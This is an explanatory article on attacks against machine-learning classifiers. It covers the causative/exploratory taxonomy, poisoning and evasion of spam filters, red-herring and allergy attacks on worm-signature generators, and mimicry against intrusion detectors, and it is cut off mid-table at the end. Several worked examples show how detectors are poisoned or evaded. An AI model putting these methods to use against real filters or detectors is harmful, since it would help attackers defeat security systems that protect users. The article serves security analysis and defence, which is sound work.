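# Attacks on machine-learning systems: the causative and exploratory classes and how to use them in a security analysis

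## What a learning system is and how it came to be attacked

A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them, which exposes it to attacks that ordinary software does not face. Someone with no access to the code may still supply some of the examples or search for inputs that the finished system gets wrong. An attack that influences training, usually through the training examples, is *causative*. When it works through the data, it is now commonly called poisoning. An attack that leaves training alone and exploits or investigates the finished system is *exploratory*. The best-known exploratory attack is evasion, where the attacker alters a hostile input until the system accepts it.

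The terms "causative" and "exploratory" come from the University of California, Berkeley, where Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* classifying attacks by their influence on training, the security goal they violate and how specific their target is. A defender who can classify an attack this way has a fair idea of what to measure and which defences could apply.

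### A classifier and its two kinds of error

A learner is a procedure that turns examples into rules, and a model is what it produces. In supervised learning, each training example is labelled with the right answer. The usual model in security work is a binary classifier, a function *f* that takes an input *x*, such as an email or a network connection, and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for benign. Some products return more than two answers. SpamBayes, a spam filter that the Berkeley group later attacked, has a third label, "unsure". *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) nevertheless uses only two labels, on the grounds that most systems in practice make one important distinction, for instance between mail the user will see and mail the user won't.

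The filter that Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described is simple enough to work by hand. Paul Graham, a programmer, started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word occurred in either pile. A word that occurs *b* times in *n_b* spam messages and *g* times in *n_g* legitimate ones gets the score

$$p = \frac{b/n_b}{2g/n_g + b/n_b}$$

Graham capped each ratio at 1, kept the score between 0.01 and 0.99 and skipped rare words. The factor 2 is a deliberate bias in favour of legitimate mail. For a new message the filter picks the fifteen words whose scores lie farthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

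$$P = \frac{\prod p_i}{\prod p_i + \prod (1-p_i)}$$

Mail with *P* above 0.9 counts as spam. In Graham's data "sex" scored 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, which together give 0.9997. If the sender adds "perl" and "python", which both scored 0.01 because Graham wrote to his friends about programming, *P* falls to about 0.25 and the message gets through. This example is calculated from the formula, but Graham reported one real spam that got through this way because it happened to be full of programming terms.

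The model can err in two directions. A false positive is benign input that it classifies as harmful, and a false negative is harmful input that it lets through. Their costs are rarely equal: Graham reckoned that for most users a lost legitimate message is an order of magnitude worse than a spam in the inbox. A designer can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, since a lower threshold blocks more spam and more legitimate mail along with it. A single accuracy figure therefore says little about a filter. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, fixed the false-positive rate at 10% before they compared the false negatives of two filters. (They conceded that 10% sounds excessive and put part of it down to users who mislabel their own mail.)

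A network intrusion detector likewise sorts events on a network into "normal" and "intrusion". A false negative lets an exploit into the computer, and a false positive cuts off a legitimate connection. Experts used to write the rules for these detectors by hand. Learning appealed to researchers because hand-written rules often missed new kinds of intrusion.

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues strictly distinguished an *intrusion*, which targets the computer that the detector guards, from an *attack*, which targets the learner. A worm that breaks into a server is an intrusion. Sending innocuous traffic so that the detector will later classify the worm as normal is an attack, even though the traffic damages nothing by itself. If an intruder re-encodes the worm to get it past the detector, the re-encoding is an attack, while the worm is still an intrusion.

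### What the learner minimises

A learner needs a criterion for picking one model out of the many that it could produce. Given a training set *X* of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is the true label, a common criterion is regularised empirical risk minimisation:

$$f^* = \underset{f \in \Omega}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{(x,y) \in X} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \rho(f)$$

Ω is the set of candidate models. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the answer *f*(*x*) is when the right answer is *y*; a common choice is the squared difference. The sum is the total error on the training data. Designers use it in place of the actual harm mistakes cause, which they can seldom write down exactly.

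A lookup table that stores every training example with its label would reduce the sum to zero, but it could not classify any message outside the table. This failure is called overfitting, and the second term guards against it. The function ρ measures the complexity of a model, for instance by adding up the squares of its parameters, and the weight λ sets how much simplicity counts relative to error on the data. When λ is zero, the learner minimizes only that error, while a large λ keeps it near a simple model unless the evidence against that model is strong. SpamBayes also fits this scheme. Its penalty is a statistical prior that smooths the score of each word, with λ equal to 1.

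The penalty matters for security because it limits how much a few examples can change the model. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that a learner that relies on prior assumptions is harder for an attacker to manipulate but also adapts less well to honest data. Lowd and Meek encountered the same trade-off with exploratory attacks. When they retrained one of their filters with a stronger penalty (about ten times the λ in the objective above), their attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to fool than the one they compared it with, and they expected that an even stronger penalty would reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

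### Stationarity, and why retraining cuts both ways

Minimising error on old data makes sense only if new data resemble the old. Formally, this condition is stationarity, the assumption that training data and later data come from the same distribution. If stationarity holds and overfitting is limited, low error in training predicts low error in use. Researchers check this prediction on evaluation data kept out of training. Lowd and Meek, for example, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages from before 1 May 2004 and tested on 10,000 that other users received between 1 and 8 May.

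Real data drift, so the stationarity assumption is never quite true. Ordinary drift does not depend on the model, but an attacker chooses data with the model in mind. Suppose that a filter misses 1% of spam in evaluation. That figure is an average over the spam that happened to arrive. A spammer who finds one message that the filter misses, and sends it a million times, gets a miss rate close to 100%. The evaluation measured the filter correctly but could not reveal this risk, because it assumed that nobody would choose messages to get past the filter. An attacker who can influence the training data does the damage earlier. The learner then minimises its objective as designed, but on examples that do not represent the mail to come. Barreno and colleagues, writing in 2010, saw learning under a broken stationarity assumption as the crux of secure learning.

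The usual response to drift is to retrain the model. Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), describes a loop in which the learner trains on a data set, the resulting model classifies new data, and the system merges that data into the old set at the next retraining. Anyone who can send the system an input may therefore be able to add a small part of its training data.

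In their 2008 attack on the SpamBayes filter, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed that an attacker could get messages into the training data. They called this the contamination assumption and considered how it could hold for an organisation that retrains its filter about once a week. If the organisation retrains on all incoming mail, the attacker's messages enter automatically. If people label the training mail by hand, the messages enter correctly labelled as spam. If the organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker can try to write messages that the current filter misclassifies. An attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

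Retraining is still useful against exploratory attacks. Lowd and Meek tested a filter similar to Graham's and another based on logistic regression, adding well-chosen innocent words to the spam. The Graham-like filter blocked 63% or 87% fewer spam messages, depending on the word list, and the other filter blocked almost none. When they retrained both filters on a sample that included the altered spam, both went back to blocking about as much as before the attack. Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective, and they hoped that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. But a defender who retrains often to counter exploratory attacks also gives a causative attacker more opportunities.

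### From word tricks to a framework

Researchers had applied statistical spam filtering to email by 1998, before Graham wrote his essay. In an interview with USENIX, the computing association, he said that the earlier filters had not worked very well and that what was new in his essay was a version that did. He was optimistic about spammers' countermoves because a filter that learns from each user's mail picks up new spellings by itself. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) recounts that in December 2002 he answered the objection that spammers could pad their messages with innocent words. He said they would need words unusually common in the recipient's own mail and had no way to find out what those were.

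Over the next three years several people tested that claim, with conflicting results. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, of the spam-filter project POPFile, added random words to a short spam message and got 0.04% of the variants delivered. He did better when he used a remote image in the message to detect which variants had arrived, but he had to send 10,000 messages to a single user to find a small set of words that worked. The same year Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added words from a list of common English words. With 100 of these words added, SpamBayes labelled 943 of 1,000 variants legitimate and the rest unsure. A second filter, CRM114, let none through. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, on which real filters rely heavily.

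Lowd and Meek explained part of the confusion in 2005. Random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. With the right list, adding 150 or fewer of them got half of the blocked spam past either filter, without any feedback from the filter. This is weaker evidence against Graham than it looks, because Lowd and Meek trained their filters for everybody, while his argument was about filters that each user trains on personal mail.

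All these attacks leave training alone. There was less work on attacks that tamper with it. Also in 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd put common words into the spam that a filter trained on, and its precision (the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In 2006, Graham-Cumming attacked a filter that retrained on its own verdicts by flooding it with spam messages that each contained one unique nonsense word. A word's spam score depends on the share of spam messages that contain it, so the extra messages lowered the score of every real spam word. Sending 341,700 of them got only 101 of 3,417 spams delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defeat, which was fair for the attacks he examined. The SpamBayes attack two years later used 1% of training messages, but it aimed to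 block legitimate mail rather than deliver spam, which turned out to be much easier.

The Berkeley paper of March 2006 came out a month after Graham-Cumming's article and covered learners in general instead of spam filters. Besides the classification, it offered a list of possible defences, labelled speculative, and a lower bound on the effort needed to attack one simple learner. The full version of 2010 recast attacks as a game between attacker and defender, sorted the existing literature into the classes and added the SpamBayes experiments as a worked example. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), three of whom had worked on the 2006 paper, acknowledged that the 2006 scheme had no place for privacy violations and added them. In these attacks, the attacker uses a model's responses to infer confidential information from its training.

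Many later papers date the field from 2014, when researchers drew wide attention to how imperceptible changes to an image can fool a deep neural network. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, instead date it from the 2004 work on spam, and complain that later researchers rediscovered phenomena that earlier work had already explored.

### Three steps from computer security

Spam also shows what happens when defenders only react. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers in 2005 began to put their text into images, where word-based filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise, much like that in the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and defenders turned to classifiers trained on visual features. Each side moved only after the other had, so defenders learned of each new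 tactic from spam that had already been delivered.

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues borrowed a different routine from computer security, a continual process of three steps:

1. Determine the classes of attack on the system.
2. Evaluate how resilient the system is against those attacks.
3. Strengthen it against them.

Their work on SpamBayes followed the steps in order. Using the classification, the group found that known attacks on deployed spam filters were mostly exploratory and aimed to get spam delivered, so they turned to causative attacks that block legitimate mail. They built a broad attack that makes the filter unreliable for nearly all mail and a narrow one that blocks a single expected message, then measured the damage at different levels of contamination of the training data. They then devised a defence that tests each candidate training message and discards those that make the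 filter noticeably worse. In a small trial by Nelson and colleagues, the defence caught every message from the broad attack and flagged no ordinary spam. It could not identify messages from the narrow attack, because that attack targets an email that has not yet arrived and its effect may not show up in tests on existing mail.

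## Set the security goals and describe the attacker

A security analysis of a learning system starts with a list of security goals and a threat model. The goals are requirements that, if violated, would compromise something worth protecting. The threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Both must be concrete enough to measure the system against later, so a goal such as "the filter is secure" is too vague. An analyst can instead count the spam that the filter misses when a spammer may change ten words per message.

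### Integrity, availability and privacy

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues split the job of a security classifier into two goals. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets. False negatives violate this goal, and a virus author wants to cause them. The availability goal is to keep attackers from interfering with normal operation. False positives tend to violate this goal because the learner itself turns legitimate users away. An unscrupulous merchant, for example, wants false positives that make a network block a competitor's web shop.

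Papers define an availability violation in different ways. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined it as so many errors, of both kinds, that the system becomes effectively unusable. The 2010 definition is denial of service, usually through false positives, and Huang and colleagues used both definitions in 2011, a few paragraphs apart. Suppose an attack makes a filter misclassify 30% of spam and 30% of legitimate mail. This is a single availability violation under the 2006 definition, but it violates both integrity and availability under the 2010 one. The later definition is easier to work with because each goal gets its own error rate, but a defender who adopts it should still record both rates under every attack.

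The word "usually" in the 2010 definition leaves room for attacks that cause no wrong answers. For example, some spam filters run slow image analysis on attachments, so an attacker could delay everyone's mail by sending enough pictures. One violation can also lead to another. A user whose filter keeps hiding legitimate mail is likely to switch it off, which lets all the spam through.

Privacy became the third goal in 2011, although the 2006 paper had already noted that a model's decision boundary, the border between the inputs it accepts and those it rejects, might reveal confidential facts about the training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a detector of malicious PDF files. The attacker adds malicious PDFs with the marks of a particular author to the training data, then checks whether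 the detector flags other files with the same marks. The detector's answers may leak information about who wrote the files it was trained on. Neither error rate measures this leak, so a privacy goal needs its own measure, such as the number of queries an attacker needs to reconstruct a user's stored fingerprint.

### Putting a price on errors

A lost order and a lost newsletter are both false positives, so error rates alone cannot rank attacks by the harm they do. For this purpose Barreno and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender a cost function each. It assigns a number to every combination of an input *x*, the model's answer *f*(*x*) and the true label *y*, and a negative cost is a benefit. The defender's total over a set *E* of inputs is

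$$\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C(x, f(x), y)$$

Suppose a mail service receives 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones a day. Its owner assigns a loss of 1 to each missed spam message and 100 to each blocked legitimate message. The filter misses 5% of the spam, for a loss of 500, and blocks 0.1% of the legitimate mail, which is only ten messages but a loss of 1,000. An attack then raises the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate mail that is blocked, from 0.1% to 10%.

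| Situation | Missed spam | Lost legitimate mail | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 500 × 1 | 10 × 100 | 1,500 |
| After the attack | 500 × 1 | 1,000 × 100 | 100,500 |
| No filter at all | 10,000 × 1 | 0 | 10,000 |

An attack that only gets spam delivered could not do this much damage here, because even if every spam message got through, the daily cost would be 10,000. The table also shows when the owner should turn the filter off. With a false-positive rate of *p*, the daily cost is 500 + 1,000,000*p*, which exceeds the 10,000 cost of having no filter once *p* is above 0.95%.

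The result depends heavily on the weight given to each kind of error. If a lost legitimate message has a weight of only 10, which is closer to Graham's estimate for most users, the break-even point rises to 9.5%. In the SpamBayes experiments, the attack with an ordinary English dictionary pushed false positives to 10%, a rate that Barreno and colleagues judged made a filter unusable. That rate is above the break-even point under either weight, which supports their judgment. For a company where one missed message can install malware on the network, a false negative may well be the more harmful error, and the owner would then have to put integrity first.

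Costs can also differ between messages. Suppose the merchant's attack blocks one extra email, an order worth 50,000. The false-positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, which no one would notice on a dashboard, but the day's cost rises by 50,000. A defender who expects attacks on particular messages therefore needs a cost function that assigns those messages their own costs.

For simplicity, the 2010 paper mostly assumes that whatever the defender loses, the attacker gains. Its argument does not depend on this assumption, and real attackers have losses that the defender does not share. For example, a spammer who garbles a sales pitch to get it past the filter will probably sell less. This limits how much the spammer will garble the pitch, so the threat model should include an estimate of the lost sales.

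### What the attacker knows

Huang and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the learning algorithm, the features and the data. Features are the measurements that represent an input to the learner, such as which words occur in an email.

The usual advice is to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs' principle says that security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Anyone could download the source code of SpamBayes, for example. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues noted that an attacker who knows nothing about the shape of the decision boundary may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes.

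A learner has nothing that quite corresponds to a cipher's key, the one secret a cipher still has. Huang and colleagues knew of no strong security guarantee from randomising the learner's starting state, and they point out that many starting states may lead to the same model. Keeping the features secret may work for a system with few installations, but many features are standard for their task, and an attacker can often approximate the unusual ones with simpler ones. The training data is easier to keep secret, since organisations often protect user data anyway, but a spammer knows the spam he sent to the filter, and everybody knows which words are common in English.

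An attack can succeed with only partial knowledge of the data. For the broad attack on SpamBayes, the attacker only had to know the victim's language and put a whole dictionary into the attack messages. An attacker who knew which words people use in email could do at least as well with a shorter list. The narrow attack worked even when the attacker could guess only some of the words in the expected message.

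An analysis can also assume that the attacker knows too much. An omniscient attacker, who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data, can rebuild the model exactly and compute the best attack on it. Huang and colleagues warn that this picture may be too pessimistic. The 2010 paper errs on the side of overestimating the attacker, as is common in computer security. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov took the same approach in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) and let their attacker see the training data. They conceded that this was generally unrealistic but defended it as a worst-case analysis, adding that a real attacker could use substitute data from the same distribution.

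Biggio and colleagues used their PDF detector to test how much less effective an attack is when the attacker designs it against a substitute for the real model. They collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and repeatedly trained a support vector machine on half of them. (This type of model places the boundary between the classes as far as it can from the nearest examples of either.) The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file. With full knowledge of the model, the attacker got almost every malicious file past the linear version of the detector after 5 to 10 additions, with the detector set to a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A second attacker, who did not know the model, labeled 100 files with the detector's own answers, trained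 a substitute on them and designed the attack against the substitute. This attack succeeded only slightly less often.

The second attacker still knew the features and the learning algorithm, and drew the 100 files from the same collection as the detector's training data. An attacker who has to gather files elsewhere may do worse. But the experiment is good evidence that hiding only the model's parameters protects very little. It also suggests using the omniscient attacker as an upper bound on what real attackers can do. A defender whose system withstands full knowledge need not argue about what the attacker knows. If the system fails, the defender should repeat the test with weaker attackers before rejecting the system.

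### What the attacker can change

Even an attacker who knows everything about a filter needs some way to act on it. Huang and colleagues describe two models of capability for attacks on data. In the *insertion model*, the attacker has complete control over a small number of examples and none over the rest. In the *alteration model*, the attacker can change many or even all of the examples, but only to a limited degree. The choice of model determines whether to express an attack's strength as a number of examples or as an amount of change.

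Spam fits the insertion model, because a spammer can write any message but can send only so many. The group used the alteration model for a detector that watches a backbone network for floods of hostile traffic. Each of its data points records the traffic on 54 links during one time slot. An attacker cannot insert an extra time slot, but he can add junk to other people's traffic in the existing ones. If he does this along the route he later wants to flood, the detector learns that large swings there are normal. When the junk raised average link traffic by 10%, an attacker who could see only the traffic at his own entry point increased the share of missed floods from 3.67% to 28%. To find the limits of the method, the group also studied an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, although no real attacker could know this.

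The features also limit what an attacker can do. SpamBayes records only whether a word appears in a message, so one email can change the scores of thousands of words, but each only slightly. The network detector has few features, but each is a quantity that the attacker can raise a lot, up to the capacity of the link. A spammer writes the body of an email but has no control over some features, such as its arrival time and the header lines that mail relays add.

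A threat model for training data also has to specify which class the attacker can contribute to and who assigns the labels. Outsiders can usually produce only malicious examples, while an insider might tamper with benign ones. SpamBayes serves individuals and small organisations, whose members have no reason to mislabel their own mail and are hard to trick into marking spam as legitimate. They are much easier to trick into marking a scrambled, spam-like message as spam, which is all an availability attack needs, so Huang and colleagues dropped integrity attacks that required mislabelled mail. They add that this reasoning fails for large webmail services, where many account holders may be malicious and can press the "not spam" button as often as they like. The network detector used no labels, so both integrity and availability attacks were feasible there.

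### From a description to an experiment

A careful description of an attacker is still only prose. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in 2014, turned it into a procedure that a designer can run before deploying a system. Their model of the attacker has four parts:

- **Goal.** The violation and the specificity from the Berkeley classification, written as a quantity that the attacker maximises or minimises.
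- **Knowledge.** What the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the model's parameters and the answers it gives to queries.
- **Capability.** Whether the attacker can reach training data or only later inputs, whether the attack changes the proportions of the classes, how many examples of each class it affects, and which features it can change and by how much.
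- **Attack strategy.** The best way to pursue the goal within those limits.

The designer chooses the first three parts. If we assume the attacker is rational, the strategy follows from them as the solution to an optimisation problem.

The next step is to produce data that look as they would under the attack. Let *A* = 1 mean that the attacker has manipulated an example and *A* = 0 that it is untouched. The examples of a class *y* then follow a mixture:

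$$p(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y, A{=}1)\,p(A{=}1 \mid y) + p(x \mid y, A{=}0)\,p(A{=}0 \mid y)$$

Examples the attacker has not manipulated follow the same distribution as the designer's collected data, so stationarity still holds for them. To add an example to a training or test set, a program draws a class, draws whether the example is manipulated, and then picks one that matches both. The designer trains and tests the classifier on these sets as usual, then repeats the process with increasingly strong attacks.

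Biggio and colleagues worked through three cases.

| | Spam filter | Fingerprint and face login | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of attack | Exploratory, integrity | Exploratory, integrity | Causative, integrity |
| Goal | Get as much spam as possible accepted | Pass as one chosen user | Get as many intrusions as possible accepted |
| Knowledge | Features, type of model, all weights | The user's identity and which traits the system checks | Features and type of learner |
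| Capability | Change up to a fixed number of words per spam | Forge one of the two traits perfectly | Add packets until they make up half of the training set |

In the spam case, the filter adds up a weight *w_i* for every word that occurs in a message, plus a constant, and accepts the message if the sum is below zero. The best strategy is to go through the words in order of the size of their weights, inserting absent words with negative weights and disguising present words with positive ones, until the allowance runs out. Suppose that a spam scores 1.5, that "meeting" is absent and weighs −1.1, and that "offer" is present and weighs 0.9. Inserting "meeting" lowers the score to 0.4, and misspelling "offer" lowers it to −0.5, so two changes are enough. (The weights are invented.)

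The experiment used 20,000 real emails in order of arrival, the first half for training and the second for testing. The designer had to choose among eight filters, built with two learning algorithms and vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. Without an attack, all eight performed about equally well. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength. Changing 30 to 50 words per message was enough to get every spam message past any of the filters. The evaluation therefore gave the designer a reason to prefer one filter, which testing without an attack had not done, even though none of the eight was secure.

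The login system compared a fingerprint and a face with stored records and combined the two scores. Forging one trait was sometimes enough to get in, although many people had assumed that an impostor would have to forge both. At a setting that admitted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors, a perfect copy of the face alone raised the share of impostors admitted to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint alone raised it to about 70%. The experiment simulated each forgery by giving the impostor the genuine user's score for that trait, which Biggio and colleagues admit may be too pessimistic. Real forgeries would presumably score lower, so 70% is better read as an upper estimate, but a rise from 0.1% to anything near it would still be a serious problem.

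For the intrusion detector, the attacker added packets to the traffic from which it learned what was normal. These packets had the same byte frequencies as real intrusions, but the attacker shuffled their bytes so that they did no harm and attracted no attention. The designer had to choose a setting, γ, that controls how tightly the model fits individual training examples. In ordinary testing, the tight fit (γ = 0.5) performed slightly better than the loose one (γ = 0.01). Once the attacker's packets made up about 1% of the training data, the tight fit performed worse, because the model had learned to treat traffic very similar to any of those packets as normal. The loose fit's performance barely changed until the attacker's packets exceeded 30% of the data.

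These results come from one web server's traffic in 2006, and the injected packets matched the later test intrusions exactly, which is the best case for the attacker. Biggio and colleagues list two intrinsic limitations of their method: it depends on the data, and it offers only general guidance on how to simulate attacks in a particular application. The designer's decision still depends on the threat model. A designer should keep the tighter fit, with its small advantage, only with good reason to think that no attacker can supply 1% of the training traffic.

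## Place an attack on the three axes

After writing down the goals and describing the attacker, an analyst can work out what kind of attack the system faces. The scheme that Barreno and colleagues published in 2010 classifies attacks along three axes.

The *influence* axis separates causative attacks, which affect training, from exploratory ones, which only exploit the finished model's mistakes. The *security violation* axis separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability.

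*Specificity* describes how narrow the attacker's aim is. A targeted attack concerns one input or a few, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a wide class of them. This axis is a sliding scale, since a spammer may want to deliver one particular message, any of twenty, or anything at all. Barreno and colleagues regard the other two axes as scales too, but in their table they divide each of the three axes into two options. This gives eight classes, shown here with attacks on a spam filter. Counting privacy as a third kind of violation would bring the total to twelve.

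| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to miss one particular spam that is coming | Train the filter to block one expected message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to miss any one of several spams | Train the filter to block normal mail in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one chosen inbox with replies to forged mail |
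| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam will get through | Flood any of several inboxes |

### Four attacks on a spam filter

In the causative integrity attack, a spammer prepares the filter for a future campaign. The filter retrains periodically on new mail, so the spammer first sends harmless messages made of the same words as the coming spam. Barreno and colleagues give the example of the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur cannot tell them apart, so once it has learned that the harmless message is legitimate, it is more likely to let the pitch through. The attack is targeted if the spammer already has one message to send, and indiscriminate if the spammer has many variants and will accept any that passes. In both forms, the filter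 must retrain before the campaign begins, and a word like "Viagra" is hard to make look legitimate because it already has a very high spam score.

In a causative availability attack, the attacker sends mail that is recognisably spam but also contains ordinary words. The learner trains on it with the correct label, spam, and so comes to treat the ordinary words as some evidence of spam. The narrow attack on SpamBayes is the targeted form of this attack, and the broad one is the indiscriminate form.

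The exploratory integrity attack is ordinary spam disguise. The spammer alters headers or swaps telltale words for synonyms until the existing filter accepts the message. In the targeted form, a particular message has to get through. In the indiscriminate form, the spammer can try modifications on several campaigns and keep whichever works, although sending many trial messages may attract attention. In both forms, it helps the spammer to be able to see which messages arrived.

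In the exploratory availability attack, the spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a large spam campaign. The victim receives bounce messages from dead addresses, out-of-office replies and angry demands to stop, and cannot find the real mail among them. Some filters now block many bounces, so the campaign may have to be large enough to bury the real mail in out-of-office replies and complaints alone. The attack can only target a person or an organisation, rather than particular messages, because the flood affects everything in the inbox.

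This fourth scenario fits the scheme less well than the others. The replies are not spam, so even a perfect filter would deliver them all. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues reserved the word "attack" for attacks on the learner, and by that standard the flood would not count, because it targets the mailbox. It belongs in the cell only because the 2010 definition of availability covers any denial of service.

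### Red herrings and outliers in a worm detector

Most of the published attacks that the 2010 paper sorted into the table targeted network defences. Several concerned systems that write worm signatures automatically. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and a signature is a pattern that a filter uses to recognise it. A polymorphic worm changes its contents with every copy, so a single long pattern will not match it. But some of its bytes have to stay the same, because only certain input triggers the software flaw it exploits. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song used these fixed bytes to build signatures out of several separate strings.

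One version of Polygraph, the conjunction learner, collects suspicious traffic and keeps every string that occurs in all of it. The filter then blocks traffic that contains all of these strings. *Paragraph*, a 2006 paper by Polygraph's designers, Newsome, Karp and Song, describes a causative integrity attack on the system, called the *red herring* attack. The attacker puts strings the worm doesn't need into its early copies. The learner finds them in every sample and makes them part of the signature, so later copies that leave them out no longer match.

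In a randomised version, the attacker has α useless strings and puts each one into each copy of the worm with probability *p*. After the learner has seen *s* copies, a given string has occurred in all of them with probability *p^s*, so about α*p^s* useless strings end up in the signature. The filter catches a new copy only if that copy happens to contain all of them. The expected share of copies that it misses is therefore

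$$F = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}$$

Raising *p* puts more useless strings into the signature but also makes new copies more likely to contain them. Setting the derivative to zero gives the attacker's best choice, *p* = *e*^(−1/*s*), which gives *F* = 1 − *e*^(−α/(*es*)). With 400 useless strings, and with *p* tuned to the sample count in each case, the filter would miss 77% of new copies after learning from 100 samples and still about 25% after 500. Delay matters a great deal with worms, because they keep spreading while the learner gathers samples. Newsome and colleagues calculated that, in a scenario that favoured the defender, Polygraph would normally stop a worm after it had infected 0.5% of the vulnerable machines, but with these attacks the worm would reach 33%.

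Every sample in this attack is a real worm, so its label is correct. Perdisci and colleagues' noise-injection attack on Polygraph instead put harmless traffic into the pool of suspicious samples. A defender can prevent noise injection by admitting only samples that demonstrably take over a program on a monitored machine, but this check doesn't stop red herrings. That is probably the paper's most useful result for defenders, because checking labels is a natural first idea against causative attacks.

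Polygraph also had a learner resembling naive Bayes, which scores each string and adds the scores, much as Graham's filter combined words. Newsome and colleagues attacked it with *correlated outliers*. The attacker again adds irrelevant strings to the worm, but picks ones that also occur in normal traffic. The learner associates these strings with worms, and the filter starts to block legitimate traffic that contains them, which is an availability violation. This technique is almost the same as the red herring attack, and the violation depends on which strings the attacker adds and how the learner uses them. An analyst who has found one attack should therefore look for the other.

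### Allergies and mimicry

A second signature generator, Autograph, first picked out machines that behaved as if infected, for example by scanning the network for victims, and then derived blocking rules from the traffic they sent. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an attack that exploits both steps. Without using a worm, the attacker's machine scans the network to make itself look infected. It then sends packets that resemble legitimate requests for some service, and Autograph produces a rule that blocks the real ones. This is a causative availability attack, and in this form it is targeted at one service.

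One defence is to test each new signature on a stock of normal traffic and discard it if it matches too much of that traffic. In a later paper, Chung and Mok argued that this does not work when normal traffic has certain common properties, and they devised two advanced allergy attacks that such a check cannot stop.

Mimicry attacks are exploratory integrity attacks. They target detectors that learn normal behaviour and raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar. One such detector, stide, examines a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) through a window of fixed length. Suppose the window covers two calls, and normal programs often call *open* then *read*, and often *read* then *write*, but never all three in a row. An exploit that calls *open*, *read*, *write* contains only familiar pairs, so stide raises no alarm, though it would with a window of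 three calls.

Tan and colleagues defeated stide in 2002 by rewriting two known exploits to reach the same end through different system calls, so that the shortest unfamiliar sequence was longer than the detector's window. Wagner and Soto independently evaded another detector, pH, in a similar way and built a tool that tests whether any disguised version of a given exploit would get through. Fogla and Lee applied the idea to network traffic, encrypting an attack so that its statistics matched those of normal packets. Barreno and colleagues conclude from the work on system calls that a detector may perform well against a known exploit and still miss an easy variant, unless it has learned something the exploit requires.

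### Why one corner of the table was nearly empty

Almost any denial-of-service attack counts as exploratory and aimed at availability, but in their 2010 paper Barreno and colleagues found few that worked through a learner. They suspected that an attacker with no control over training has better ways to shut a service down. They could still imagine attacks that do use the learner. An attacker might send intrusions with a forged sender address to a system that blocks the source of any intrusion, so that the system cuts off an innocent machine. An attacker might also exploit the slow image analysis in some spam filters, mentioned earlier.

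Eight years later, *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, still found that most attacks on availability interfered with training or used the methods of integrity attacks. Its example of denial of service at run time is an input to a self-driving car's vision system that makes the car stop immediately, so the owner cannot use it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) noted a rising number of *sponge attacks*, in which the attacker designs inputs that make a model use far more computation, and so more time or energy, than usual.

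Sponge attacks weaken the explanation from 2010, at least for services where running the model is the step that takes the most computation. For these services, flooding the network may take an attacker more effort than sending a few well-made inputs. A sponge input doesn't have to produce a wrong answer, so neither error rate reveals it. The defender has to measure the time and computation the model uses on its worst inputs and compare them with the average.

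### The two games

Barreno and colleagues also wrote the influence axis as a pair of games in which a defender and an attacker each choose procedures and the rest is calculation. The defender chooses a learning procedure *H*, which turns a data set into a model. The attacker chooses a procedure *A_E* that determines the inputs the model will face. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure *A_T* that determines the training data.

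| Step | Exploratory game | Causative game |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defender moves | Choose *H* | Choose *H* |
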